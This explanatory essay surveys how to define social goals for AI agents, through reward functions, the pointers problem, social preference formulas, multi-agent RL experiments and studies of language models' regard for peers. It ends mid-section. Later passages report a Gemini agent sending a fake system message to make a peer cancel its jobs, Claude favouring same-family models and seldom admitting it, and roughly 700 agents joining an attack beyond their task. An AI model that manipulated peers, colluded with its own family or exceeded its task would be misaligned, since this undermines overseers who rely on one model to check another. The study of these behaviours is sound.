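# Defining and achieving social and interpersonal goals in AI agents

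## What makes a goal social, and why such goals are hard to specify

A social goal is one whose satisfaction depends on another agent's payoff, goals, beliefs or attitudes, or on a relation with that agent. Helping someone, cooperating with them, earning their trust and keeping up a friendship are social goals. Getting a box onto a shelf is a physical goal, because it depends only on the state of the physical world. Engineers have well-developed mathematics for giving machines physical goals. Attempts to extend it to social goals draw on robotics, game theory, psychology and moral philosophy, and start from a few shared concepts.

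### Agents, rewards and hidden quantities

AI textbooks define an agent as anything, natural or artificial, that perceives its environment, builds an internal representation of it and acts to pursue goals. Benjamin Kuipers (2022), in *Trust and Cooperation*, uses this definition to decide what counts as social. The nodes of a computer network pass each other's traffic efficiently, but he does not call this cooperation because the nodes have too little freedom to choose what they do to count as agents.

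The usual model of an agent's choices is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. It also has a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action, and usually a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards over time. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

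Suppose a robot has to bring a cup to a table. It gets a reward of 10 if the cup arrives whole and loses 1 for every step, with no discounting. One route takes two steps over tiles, and the other takes five steps over carpet. On wet tiles the robot breaks the cup half the time, so the expected reward is 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 for the tiles and 10 − 5 = 5 for the carpet. On dry tiles the short route yields 10 − 2 = 8. The best policy is therefore to take the carpet only when the tiles are wet.

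Now suppose the camera cannot tell wet tiles from dry ones. The problem becomes a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent cannot see the whole state. Wetness is now a latent variable, which the robot has to infer. If it puts the probability of wet tiles at *p*, the short route is worth 8 − 5*p*, and the robot should take it only when *p* is below 0.6. The goal is still physical, because anyone can check whether the tiles are wet by touching them.

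*Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* (Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues, 2021) makes a goal social by changing the reward function. The reward of agent *i* becomes *r*(*g*ᵢ) + ξᵢⱼ, where *r*(*g*ᵢ) is the reward for *i*'s own physical goal and ξᵢⱼ is a term that *i* computes from its estimate of agent *j*'s goal. Agent *i* must base this estimate on *j*'s behavior because it cannot observe *j*'s reward function. In the simplest case, ξᵢⱼ is *j*'s estimated reward times a number, which is positive if *i* wants to help *j* and negative if it wants to hinder *j*. This covers goals about another agent's payoff, but not goals about what another person believes or feels, or about what two parties owe each other.

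### "Help Ana find a job"

Someone tells a software agent to "help Ana find a job". Ana is a bookkeeper who lost her job in the spring, has rent to pay, and would like to become a teacher. The instruction can be read in at least four ways.

On the employment reading, the goal is that Ana is employed. This is a physical goal by the definition above, even though it concerns a person, because a payroll record is enough to determine whether it has been met, regardless of what she wants. On the wishes reading, the goal is that Ana gets what she wants, which may be a teaching post, part-time work that leaves room for a certificate, or no job at all this year.

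On the trust reading, the goal is for Ana to trust the agent. Kuipers borrows a definition from organisational research, in which trust is the intention to accept vulnerability because one has positive expectations of another's intentions or behaviour. For Ana, that would mean letting the agent write to employers in her name even though it could embarrass her. On the relationship reading, the goal is a lasting relationship between Ana and the agent in which help is expected, so it can't be achieved at a single moment. If her contract ended in two years, she would turn to the agent as a matter of course, and if it ignored her, she would have reason to complain.

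An agent can do perfectly well on one reading and badly on another:

| What happens | Ana is employed | Ana gets what she wants | Ana trusts the agent | Lasting relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends out 200 applications in her name and accepts the first offer, night shifts in a warehouse | yes | no | no | no |
| The agent advises her to turn the offer down and finish a teaching certificate, and she gladly does | no | on the way | probably | possible |
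| The agent praises her weak applications every evening | no | no | yes | in appearance |
| The agent finds her a teaching post, and then its maker shuts the service down | yes | yes | yes | no |

A reward function based on a signed contract would give the warehouse agent the maximum score. The flattering agent is perhaps more worrying, because Ana's trust in it is real but the agent lacks trustworthiness, which is how far it deserves her reliance. The sentence "help Ana find a job" fits all of these readings, and most people who said it would mean some mixture they had never spelled out, so whoever builds the agent has to choose what the goal means.

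### For her sake, for gain, or by rule

Suppose the builder settles on the wishes reading. Ana's good can still enter the agent's decisions in quite different ways.

Ana's good can be a term in the reward function, so that the agent gains whenever she does. This is the nearest formal counterpart to wanting someone's good for its own sake. It fits a description of interpersonal trust that Kuipers quotes, in which we trust people who "encapsulate our interests" in their own. Alternatively, the reward function might contain only subscription income, and Ana's good would then matter because satisfied users renew. Kuipers also cites Adam Smith's butcher, who provides dinner out of self-interest. Or the agent may be under a rule about how to treat people, such as never misstating anyone's qualifications. In an MDP, such a rule removes certain actions before the agent adds up any rewards. Kuipers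 borrows from John Rawls the idea of a society as people who recognise certain rules of conduct as binding and mostly follow them.

The three designs produce the same behaviour until their goals conflict. Suppose Ana will cancel her subscription on the day she signs a job contract. The agent that maximises subscription income then does best by keeping her searching. The agent that benefits when Ana benefits gets her hired, and it adds a false line to her CV if that would work and nobody would find out. The agent under the rule leaves the line out, and Ana may not get the job.

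Wanting another's good as a means isn't always so fragile. Smith's arrangement can serve customers well, but Kuipers points out that it needs many buyers and sellers, none of them big enough to escape competition. Ana can't replace an agent that holds her whole work history and correspondence as easily as she could switch butchers. Kuipers also thinks that trustworthy conduct is often "non-obvious self-interest", since people who exploit their partners get fewer partners later. If so, a purely self-interested agent would have some reason to adopt the rule. That reason is weakest when nobody can detect a breach, which is also when Ana most needs the agent to follow the rule.

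### What the agent can see

An agent serving Ana's wishes can't observe them directly, so it has to rely on proxies, which are observable stand-ins such as what she types, the ratings she gives and the choices she makes. Ana types "anything will do" because she is tired, and gives five stars because the conversation was pleasant. When she accepts the warehouse job, it could mean that she likes warehouse work, or that she longs to teach but wrongly believes no school would hire her.

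Proxies fail in practice too. Kuipers describes an insurance company's health care model, examined by Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019, that used the cost of treatment as a proxy for the severity of disease. Minority patients had historically received less, and less costly, treatment for the same severity, so the model classed their illnesses as milder than those of other patients with the same clinical evidence. The builders had overlooked the gap between cost and illness, and nobody had set out to exploit it. An agent that optimises hard against a proxy has an incentive to find such gaps, including those it can create by influencing the person.

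Even unlimited observations of a person's behavior are not enough to identify their values, because many different sets of values are consistent with everything the person does. Abram Demski (2021) calls this the identifiability problem in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*. He cites a result by Stuart Armstrong that preferring simple explanations does not solve it. A learner can still infer the exact opposite of the person's values if it also adjusts its account of how the person errs. People infer each other's wishes fairly well, so they must rely on prior assumptions, and Armstrong suggests building such assumptions into the machine.

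### The pointers problem

A deeper difficulty would remain even if the agent could read Ana's mind. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) asks what it would mean for an AI system to learn what somebody values.

Wentworth models a person as an ideal reasoner with a world-model, a network of variables linked by cause and effect. Some of the variables are observations, such as the light reaching the eye. Most are latent (not directly observed), such as trees, cars, and other people's moods. The person has a utility function *u*, a rule that scores how good things are, and picks the action with the highest expected *u*. Wentworth's central claim is that the inputs to *u* are mostly latent variables. For example, people want their friends to be happy, but they can't observe happiness directly, and what looks like a smile may be a grimace.

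He adds that people care about the actual values of these variables, not their own estimates of them. People may want someone who went missing ten years ago to be living well, even if they never find out. A system that only convinced them that the missing person was well would achieve nothing they wanted. *The Pointers Problem Distilled*, a later summary, concludes that systems that learn only from human feedback optimise people's estimates of their values, so these systems are not penalised for suffering that nobody can see.

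The variables a person cares about are defined inside the person's model, but the person wants them satisfied in the world. Some may have no counterpart there, as in Wentworth's example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. The pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, if any do. A helper that reasons with the person's model inherits its mistakes, but if it uses a better model, the thing it is supposed to promote may not be defined there. For example, Ana wants "a job that suits her", but the agent may have an excellent statistical model of pay, hours, commuting and staff turnover in which nothing corresponds to suiting her.

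This also answers the objection that a social goal, such as one about Ana's wishes, is just a physical goal about her brain, since her mind is part of the world. That may be true in principle, but nobody can write down the function that would define the goal in physical terms. The pointers problem is the problem of saying which function that would be.

Demski accepts most of this but doubts that the remedy is to translate between two models, as he reads Wentworth to propose, because a good translation may not exist. His example is depression, which people talk about as one hidden condition, though many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. An AI system might understand all these phenomena without having a single variable for depression. It should not aim to convince people that depression has been cured, nor should it fall back on their cruder picture. Demski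 proposes that the person being helped should have grounds to believe that the system's estimates track the truth about the condition. The estimates need not match the person's own, and a system that aimed for a match would just be trying to fool the person. Patients already reason this way when they trust a psychiatrist's judgement of their depression above their own.

That seems the right standard for Ana's agent, though it requires Ana to judge whether the agent deserves to be believed. Demski also describes a problem that would remain even if all of this succeeded. Human values can be changed, so a system told to satisfy them while still uncertain what they are has an incentive to make them easier to satisfy.

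Language models already use words like "happy" and "suitable" much as people do. This weakens the more speculative worries that an agent's concepts won't match ours, but using a word correctly doesn't make an agent pursue what the word refers to. If training rewards the agent for Ana's ratings, it can interpret "a suitable job" exactly as she does and still aim for high ratings.

Wentworth has since looked for cases where correspondence is guaranteed. *Natural Latents* (2025), which he wrote with David Lorell, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for guaranteeing that a latent variable in one agent's model can be translated into another's. Roughly, the variable must account for all the connection between several observable parts of the world, and it must be recoverable from those parts even when some are missing. The bias of a bent coin, for example, explains why the tosses resemble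 each other, and any long run of tosses reveals it. The result is at best a partial answer, because it is unclear whether "what Ana wants" meets the conditions. A settled wish to teach might show up throughout her conduct, while a passing reluctance to move house might show up only once. *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth and Lorell's progress report, describes natural latents as a major foothold and says that their main focus has since shifted. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) identifies big gaps in this literature and too few precisely worked examples.

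### When everyone's payoff is known

Hidden minds are only half of the trouble. Suppose Ana and another applicant, Ben, each have an agent, and each agent can either describe its client honestly (cooperate) or exaggerate (defect). If both are honest, recruiters believe them and both clients do well. If one exaggerates, its client gets the interviews. If both exaggerate, recruiters stop reading. In the table the first number in each cell is the payoff to Ana's side and the second the payoff to Ben's:

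| | Ben's agent cooperates | Ben's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ana's agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. If Ben's agent cooperates, Ana's agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Ben's agent defects, Ana's agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Ana's agent does better by defecting in either case. The same holds for Ben's agent, so both defect and get 1 when they could have had 3. This is an example of a social dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, yet all do worse when all defect than when all cooperate. Both agents get this bad result even though nothing is latent, since they know every payoff and each pursues a perfectly well-specified goal.

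Kuipers argues that the fault lies in the standard model, which leaves trustworthiness out of the utility measure. In his version of the game, which uses jail terms, he adds 1 to a player's utility for cooperating and subtracts 1 for defecting, and cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the partner does. With the payoffs above, the same correction would make both moves worth 4 against a cooperator, so the bonus and penalty would have to exceed 1 for cooperation to be strictly better.

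Some critics complain that the altered game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Kuipers answers that the change is intended, because when maximising utility leads to an outcome obviously worse than an available alternative, the model has probably omitted something. Others object that utilities should include only objective quantities such as money or jail time. He replies that a poker player who ignored the opponents' character would play badly. This shows that character is worth estimating, but not quite that it belongs in the payoff. His correction also rewards the cooperative move itself, whatever the motive, so it is closer to a rule about conduct than to concern for the partner. A more direct remedy would put the partner's payoff into the agent's own utility. Kuipers (2023) observes in *AI and Society* that game theory has always allowed utilities that take everyone's utility into account,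 but its users seldom define them that way.

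## Giving weight to another agent's payoff

Some economists put other people's payoffs into utilities to explain generosity in laboratory games. In the dictator game, one subject gets some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger. Someone who cared only about money would give nothing, but most subjects give between 10% and 50%, as Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) note in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Economists call the formulas for such behaviour social preferences, and an engineer can use these formulas as reward functions.

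### The formulas

The simplest social preference multiplies the other agent's payoff by a number and adds it to the agent's own:

*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ + *w* × *r*ⱼ

Here *r*ᵢ is agent *i*'s own payoff, *r*ⱼ is the other agent's payoff, and *w* is the social preference weight. An agent with *w* = 0 is selfish, and an agent with *w* = 1 cares about the other's payoff as much as its own. An agent with a negative *w* is spiteful, since it gains when the other loses.

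David Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, let the weight depend on what the other player is like. For two players his formula is:

*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ + [(*a*ᵢ + λ*a*ⱼ) / (1 + λ)] × *r*ⱼ

Each player has an altruism coefficient *a* between −1 and 1, which is negative for spiteful players. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the weight *i* gives to *j*'s payoff depends on *j*'s coefficient. If λ is 0, *i* gives every player's payoff the same weight, however altruistic or spiteful they are. The weight is the average of the two players' coefficients when λ is 1, so a player with *a* = 0.8 gives a weight of 0.8 to an equally altruistic partner, 0.4 to a selfish one with *a* = 0, and 0.2 to a mildly spiteful one with *a* = −0.4. Players can't see each other's coefficients, so they have to guess them from behavior.

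Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that people dislike unequal outcomes. For two players:

*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − α × max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − β × max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0)

When *i*'s payoff is lower than the other player's, *i* loses α for each unit of the gap. When it is higher, *i* loses β for each unit. With more players, the formula averages the gaps over all the others. Hughes and colleagues describe α and β as crude models of envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt thought that α is usually larger than β because people mind being behind more than being ahead, but experiments have given mixed support for this.

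Psychologists often express the same kind of concern as an angle, called social value orientation. Plot an agent's own payoff along the horizontal axis and the other's up the vertical axis. The angle θ is the direction in which the agent would most like the outcome to move:

*U*ᵢ = cos θ × *r*ᵢ + sin θ × *r*ⱼ

Dividing by cos θ gives the first formula again, with *w* = tan θ. A selfish agent has θ = 0°, and an agent that counts both payoffs equally has θ = 45°. At 90° the agent cares only about the other agent's payoff, which no finite *w* can represent.

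### The prisoner's dilemma with social preferences

In the prisoner's dilemma between Ana's and Ben's agents, each agent got 3 if both were honest and 1 if both exaggerated. If only one exaggerated, it got 5 and the honest agent got 0. The table shows the utility Ana's agent gets from each move once it has a social preference. Each cell lists the utility for cooperating first, then for defecting.

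| Ana's agent | If Ben's agent cooperates | If Ben's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 or 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Weight *w* on Ben's payoff | 3 + 3*w* or 5 | 5*w* or 1 + *w* |
| Inequity-averse | 3 or 5 − 5β | −5α or 1 |

Ana's agent gives weight *w* to the payoff of Ben's side. If Ben's agent cooperates, cooperating lowers the payoff of Ana's side by 2 and raises that of Ben's by 3, so it is the best move when *w* is at least 2/3. If Ben's agent defects, cooperating lowers the payoff of Ana's side by only 1 and raises that of Ben's by 4, so a weight of 1/4 is enough. As angles, these thresholds are about 34° and 14°.

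An agent with a weight of 1/2 therefore exploits cooperators and cooperates with defectors, because its cooperation helps the partner more, relative to what the agent gives up, when the partner is defecting. Hardly anyone who asked for a moderately kind agent would have intended this.

The inequity-averse agent does the reverse. Against a cooperator, it prefers cooperating, which gives it 3, to defecting, which gives it 5 − 5β, as long as β is at least 2/5. Against a defector, it always defects, because cooperating would leave it with nothing and behind the other agent. Guilt doesn't change this, however strong it is, because it applies only to an agent that is ahead.

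Hughes and colleagues help explain this by distinguishing two reasons to defect. Greed is the temptation to exploit a cooperator, and fear is the worry about being exploited. The prisoner's dilemma contains both. If both agents have weights between 1/4 and 2/3, the fear disappears and the greed remains, which turns the game into chicken, where the stable outcomes are the two in which one agent exploits the other. If both agents are inequity-averse with β above 2/5, the greed disappears and the fear remains. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. Only weights above 2/3 for both agents make mutual cooperation the single stable outcome.

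An agent with such a weight cooperates unconditionally, and a selfish partner can exploit it forever. If *w* is 1, the agent assigns a value of 5 to the outcome where Ana gets 0 and Ben gets 5, but only 2 to mutual defection. It therefore does well by its own reward function when Ben exploits it, even though Ana, who hired it, gets nothing.

Conditional cooperation protects Ana but requires estimating the probability *p* that Ben's agent will cooperate. The inequity-averse agent should cooperate when *p*(5β − 2) is at least (1 − *p*)(1 + 5α). With β = 0.6 and no envy (α = 0), *p* must be at least 1/2. Raising α to 0.8 raises that threshold to 5/6. Envy doesn't affect the agent's choice when it is sure its partner will cooperate, but when it is unsure, envy makes it need much more confidence before cooperating. Two such agents could easily end up defecting against each other even though both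 would prefer to cooperate.

### Training agents with social preferences

A matrix game like this one lists "cooperate" as an option, but in most real situations an agent has to work out how to cooperate, and the harm from not cooperating may come much later. Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind put the Fehr–Schmidt formula into reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error, to see whether it would help in such situations.

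The experiments used two five-player video games in which players collect apples worth 1 point each. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earns no points. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch never recovers if players take all its apples. Players in both games can fine each other. The player who imposes the fine loses 1 point, and the target loses 50.

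Comparing rewards step by step would be meaningless in these games, because one agent may simply eat an apple a second before another. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running total, which shrinks by a fixed proportion at every step and grows with each new reward. The agents observe everyone's running totals, and the envy and guilt penalties apply to the gaps between them.

This changes what the parameters mean. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. A β of 0.05 would have no effect in the matrix game above, where the threshold was 2/5, but in the video games an agent incurs the penalty again at every step for as long as it stays ahead. If the running total kept 95% of its value at each step, one extra apple would eventually count 20 times, and a β of 0.05 would cancel its entire value.

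Selfish agents did badly in both games. In *Cleanup*, groups of five agents with guilt learned to cooperate, with two of them regularly clearing large amounts of waste, while envy didn't help. In *Harvest*, guilt helped only slightly even when all five agents had it, but a single envious agent kept the orchard alive by fining players who took too much. Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily agents can find the right behaviour by trial and error. In *Cleanup*, an agent that is ahead soon discovers that cleaning shrinks the gap, because it makes apples grow for the others. In *Harvest*, the agents need to hold back, and they learn this from fines that come at the right moment.

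Neither solution is very attractive. The envious agents wasted a lot of reward on fines, each of which destroys as much value as 51 apples. The agents with guilt avoided these losses, but Hughes and colleagues admit they were "quite exploitable", and they cooperated successfully only when most of the group shared their guilt. The unconditional cooperator above had the same problem more severely.

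Another of their tests casts some doubt on what the formula contributes. When they delayed the guilt penalty in *Cleanup* or the envy penalty in *Harvest*, the benefit vanished. They interpret this to mean that inequity works as an early warning, because it shows up immediately, while selfish learners struggle to connect a greedy action with a collapse hundreds of steps later. So some of the improvement probably has little to do with valuing fairness, and a well-timed penalty on greedy actions might produce part of it even if that penalty ignored the other players' rewards.

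Hughes and colleagues argue for using envy and guilt instead of training every agent to maximise the group's total payoff, because an agent trained on the total gets rewarded for work that others did, a problem that grows with the size of the group. The total may also be private information.

Kevin McKee and colleagues, also at DeepMind, followed in 2020 with *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*. They gave agents social value orientations and compared groups whose members all had the same orientation with groups that had a mix of orientations. Agents trained in the mixed groups learned policies that performed better and generalised more widely.

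Unlike the weighted sum, their version of the angle penalizes the agent for the difference between a target angle and the angle of the rewards that the players actually get. In the prisoner's dilemma, a target of 45° fits mutual cooperation and mutual defection equally well, since both split the payoff evenly. With a large enough penalty, the agent cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, just like the inequity-averse agent. An agent at 45° under the weighted sum cooperates with everyone. The label "prosocial agent at 45°" could therefore describe two agents that respond to defectors in opposite ways.

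### How people judge such agents

None of this shows whether people would want to deal with the agents. For *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) recruited 501 people to play *Coins* with trained agents. Two players of different colours move around a small room picking up coins in either colour. A player gains 1 point for every coin they take, but if the coin is in the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. A selfish player takes every coin, while a player that gives weight *w* to the other's payoff values a coin in the other's colour at 1 − 2*w*, so it should leave those coins alone once *w* exceeds 1/2.

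The researchers trained a selfish agent, with a target of 0°, and a prosocial one, with a target of 45°. The prosocial agent learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but it learned to avoid coins in the other colour. The researchers also made a clumsy version of each agent by overriding half of its moves. In the first two studies, a total of 200 people played one-minute rounds with all four agents for real money, rated each agent's warmth and competence, and said which of two partners they preferred.

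People could easily tell the agents apart, even though the agents only walked around and picked up coins. They rated the prosocial agents as much warmer and the steady agents as more competent. These ratings predicted participants' preferences better than the participants' own scores did. In the first study, the ratings accounted for 44% of the variation in preferences and the scores for 36%. In the second, which raised all rewards so that nobody could lose points, the figures were 50% and 21%.

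Warmth had the largest effect on which partner people preferred. Each extra unit of relative warmth multiplied the odds of preferring a partner by 2.2 in the first study and 2.6 in the second. Competence counted slightly against a partner, which the researchers had not expected. A skilled selfish partner takes more of the player's coins, which may explain part of this, and people did prefer the clumsy selfish agent to the steady one. It can't explain all of it, because the effect remained after the researchers controlled for the player's score.

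People may not act on the preferences they state, so a third study gave 301 people a choice with consequences. Each played one round with a single agent, then chose whether to play the next round with the same agent or alone. Warmth again predicted their choice, with each one-unit increase roughly doubling the odds of staying with the agent. Competence made no detectable difference.

One player wrote of a selfish agent, "I felt anger and hatred towards this green character." Others felt guilty about having taken points from a prosocial agent and tried to stop. Their guilt suggests that people may exploit an unconditional cooperator less than a selfish agent would, although McKee and colleagues mention other research in which people were keen to exploit benevolent AI. A minute of coin collecting is also weak evidence of how someone would treat an assistant over a year.

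McKee and colleagues suggest that designers could train agents directly on people's preferences, but warn that this is risky. Perceived warmth is a proxy. In *Coins*, an agent could earn it only by giving up points, but an agent that can talk has ways to seem warm without giving up as much.

### From written weights to measured ones

Most agents that researchers now place in social dilemmas are language models, and nobody has written a social preference weight into them. Any regard they have for others comes from training on human text and later training in how to behave, so researchers have to measure it.

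Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) review this work in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, and its findings are mixed. Akata and colleagues found that language models did well in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where self-interest is rewarded, but poorly in games that require coordination. Piatti and colleagues found that most models they tested exhausted a shared resource. In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde and colleagues report that current frontier models defect by default unless they have a mechanism such as contracts. Kundu and colleagues (2026) found that models cooperate more with partners described as similar to them.

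Cassel and colleagues, who work at Anthropic or are part of its fellowship programme, studied how models treat other models outside such stylised games. They define welfare regard as a tendency to consider the good or harm that one's actions may do to possible welfare subjects, for those subjects' own sake and regardless of their use to anyone else. A welfare subject is a being whose life can go well or badly. Whether language models are welfare subjects is contested, and the definition doesn't require that they are.

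The definition also leaves open what is good for such a being. An agent might care about another's experiences or about whether the other gets what it wants. Giving computing time to a stuck agent might serve either, so the researchers couldn't separate the two in practice and measured regard as a whole.

The study tested five models (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) in seven settings. In one, the model manages a subagent whose code attracts abusive review comments, and the test is whether the model comforts the subagent or reports the reviewer. In another, the model's jobs fill a shared computing queue, and a second agent cannot start its work unless the model gives up some slots. In a third, a peer complains on a message board about a difficult proof, and in a fourth, a user asks the model to build an experiment that would distress another model. Two more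 involve other kinds of resource sharing, and in the last, the model monitors a hostile conversation between agents.

Averaged over all the settings, Claude showed apparent regard 38% of the time and the other models between 27% and 32%. The models also differed widely in the kind of regard they showed. Grok almost never comforted anyone but gave up queue slots more readily than any other model. Claude offered more comfort than material help, and GPT-5.5 did the opposite. In the formulas above, only the material help is strong evidence about *w*. A kind word barely reduces the speaker's own payoff, so even a tiny weight would be enough to produce it.

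Some of Claude's behaviour does look as if it gives a weight to another agent's payoff. In three of six hostile conversations, Claude, acting as a monitor, always stepped in when doing so left fewer than three other conversations unreviewed, and stepped in less often as that number rose towards 200. In the other three, the number made no difference. But Claude nearly always shared computing capacity when its instructions made it a steward of everyone's work, and almost never did when they made it responsible for one service. Accounting for this would require several values of *w* for the same model in the same situation.

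### Favouring one's own family

Claude also showed regard more often towards Claude models (48% of the time) than towards others (36%). Gemini favoured its own family too, while Grok treated other Grok models worse than it treated models from other families.

To find out what drove this, Cassel and colleagues separated the recipient's label from the model behind it. In a setting where agents share resources, Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 in 51% of sessions when it was labeled Opus 4.8, but gave them to Opus 4.8 in only 15% of sessions when it was labeled GPT-5.5. The label had a clear effect, while the underlying model had no significant effect, even though the two models behave differently. Levine's formula also gives different weights to different partners, but it bases them on how altruistic each partner is, whereas the weight in this experiment depended on the partner's label.

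Claude rated the two models' abilities about equally and gave no sign in its visible text of trusting either more, which would have been a possible defence of some favouritism. Its stated reasons did differ, since it mostly justified giving resources to a peer labelled Claude as efficient and refusing other peers as necessary to focus on its own task. Cassel and colleagues worry that a lender's agent could offer less credit to customers whose agents come from another company, and that monitors could overlook misconduct by models from their own family.

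Claude also voiced more concern for experimental subjects that were larger models. Across 66 open models, the rank correlation between parameter count and the concern Claude voiced was 0.86, and the subject's measured ability did not improve the prediction. This may be reasonable if larger models are more likely to have something like welfare, but Claude knew only the model's name.

### Why behaviour cannot settle the motive

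Cassel and colleagues claim only apparent regard. A model that shares its slots might be using sharing as a means to some larger goal, imitating what a considerate person would do, or extending its trained helpfulness to anyone who asks. It might also think the other agent is working for the same people, or count that agent as part of itself. A model that adds an exit option to a distressing experiment might be avoiding anything that resembles harm, whether or not it thinks the subject has welfare.

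The worked dilemma contains a small version of this problem. Against a cooperator, three agents make the same move: one that gives its partner's payoff a weight of 0.8, an inequity-averse one with β = 0.6, and one that follows a rule never to exaggerate. Against a defector, the inequity-averse agent moves differently from the other two. Those two could be separated by lowering the benefit to the partner until the agent that weighs payoffs stops cooperating, while the one that follows the rule continues. These tests work because the list of candidates is short and each has a formula. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so a new situation that rules out one explanation still leaves others possible.

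Claude's outputs and summaries of its reasoning reveal little about the motive. Cassel and colleagues searched both for acknowledgements of bias in cases where the recipient was also Claude. They found an acknowledgement that the recipient's identity had influenced Claude in 10% of cases, a denial in 3%, and no mention of the identity in 71%. They suggest examining the model's internal workings or running experiments that change one suspected cause at a time, but they did not use these methods to identify the motive.

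Different motives for helping another agent lead to different behaviour elsewhere. In July 2026, roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face that went beyond their assigned task. Investigators at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents joined out of "a general inclination to help their peers". If the agents cared about each other's welfare, they might also shield each other from shutdown. If they regarded the whole swarm as themselves, as Cassel and colleagues think possible, they might have no such concern for an outsider. The difference matters in practice because many safety schemes use one model to check another.

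### Do games tell us anything about real interactions?

Sceptics doubt that any of the results from matrix games carry over to real life. A matrix game labels the cooperative move, fixes the payoffs and leaves out conversation, reputation and third parties. A language model's training data also contains a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, so a cooperative answer may reflect that text, and changing the story can change the model's choice even when the payoffs stay the same. A model may also cooperate because it is bad at pursuing its own advantage, in which case the cooperation could disappear as the model improves.

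Much of this is right, and the experiments by Hughes and colleagues support it. Guilt solved one apple game but barely helped in the other, a difference nobody could have predicted from the payoff matrix. Models' written answers can also be a poor guide to their actions. *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight* describes a benchmark that tests whether concern for animals affects an agent's bookings as well as its written answers. In one set of travel-booking tests, nine of ten models scored below chance.

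Still, the matrix game shows what a definition of kindness commits an agent to, which realistic tests can't. A designer can work out from a two-by-two table, with little effort, that a weight of 1/2 makes an agent exploit cooperators and yield to defectors. The more realistic settings of Cassel and colleagues are a clear improvement for predicting what a deployed agent will do, although most of them involve only one other agent and the models may sometimes treat the setting as a test. Their results also support the sceptics' complaint about framing, because the description of a role changed behaviour more than the identity of the recipient did.

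### Whose units?

A more basic objection is that the formulas depend on the scale of Ben's payoffs, even though that scale doesn't affect his choices. If all his payoffs are multiplied by ten, he still chooses the same way, because 50 is better than 30 just as 5 is better than 3. But Ana's agent, which puts weight *w* on Ben's payoff, now needs only *w* = 1/15 to cooperate with a cooperator and 1/40 to cooperate with a defector. With a weight of 0.1, it switches from defecting against everyone to cooperating with everyone.

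An inequity-averse agent reacts in the opposite way. Mutual cooperation now gives Ana's side 3 and Ben's side 30, so the agent is far behind. With β = 0.6 and α = 0.8, it used to cooperate with cooperators, but now envy makes it defect. Inequity aversion also depends on where each scale starts. Adding 2 to all of Ben's payoffs makes no difference to an agent with a fixed weight, but it makes an even split look uneven to an inequity-averse agent.

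Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility. Game experiments avoid it because the designer rewards everyone in apples or coins, and the agents compare those. Ana's and Ben's agents could compare numbers of interviews in the same way, but an interview matters more to Ana, whose rent is due, than to Ben if he already has a job and is just curious about other jobs.

One common remedy is to rescale each person's payoffs so that the worst outcome counts as 0 and the best as 1. This removes the factor of ten, but it also treats Ana and Ben as having equal stakes, so losing a flat counts the same as missing a slightly better office. Builders who rescale payoffs this way should know that they are making a moral judgement.

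The agent could instead look for signs of how much each person cares. Claude did something like this in a test by Cassel and colleagues, where it had to choose between doing its own task and helping a struggling peer. It kept to its own task when the peer's messages showed moderate distress or less, and almost always helped when the distress was high. But such signs are easy to fake, and an agent that responds to them gives others a reason to exaggerate. In the computing-queue setting, one Gemini agent that wanted slots sent a fake system message telling the other agent to cancel its jobs. The other agents generally recognized such tricks, but a claim of distress is harder to check.

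This difficulty is milder when the agent has only one other party to consider. A weight of 0.1 on Ben's enlarged payoffs has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the original ones, so the builder can adjust *w* until the agent strikes an acceptable balance between Ana and Ben. With a third applicant, adjusting a single *w* is not enough, because it doesn't change the relative scale of Ben's payoffs and the newcomer's, which determines which of them the agent helps. The builder can't infer that relative scale from their choices, since each would make the same choices on any scale.

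## Inferring what another person wants and believes

The formulas for weighing another agent's payoff assume that the payoff is known. It was known in *Coins* and the apple games because the designers fixed it in points. An agent that helps Ana must replace *r*ⱼ with an estimate, which is then multiplied by the social preference weight *w*. If the agent wrongly thinks that warehouse work suits her best, it steers her towards a warehouse, and a larger *w* makes it give up more of its own payoff to do so. If it has no idea what she wants, it rates every job as equally good for her. The social term then adds the same amount to every option, so the agent chooses as a selfish one would.

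### Inverse planning

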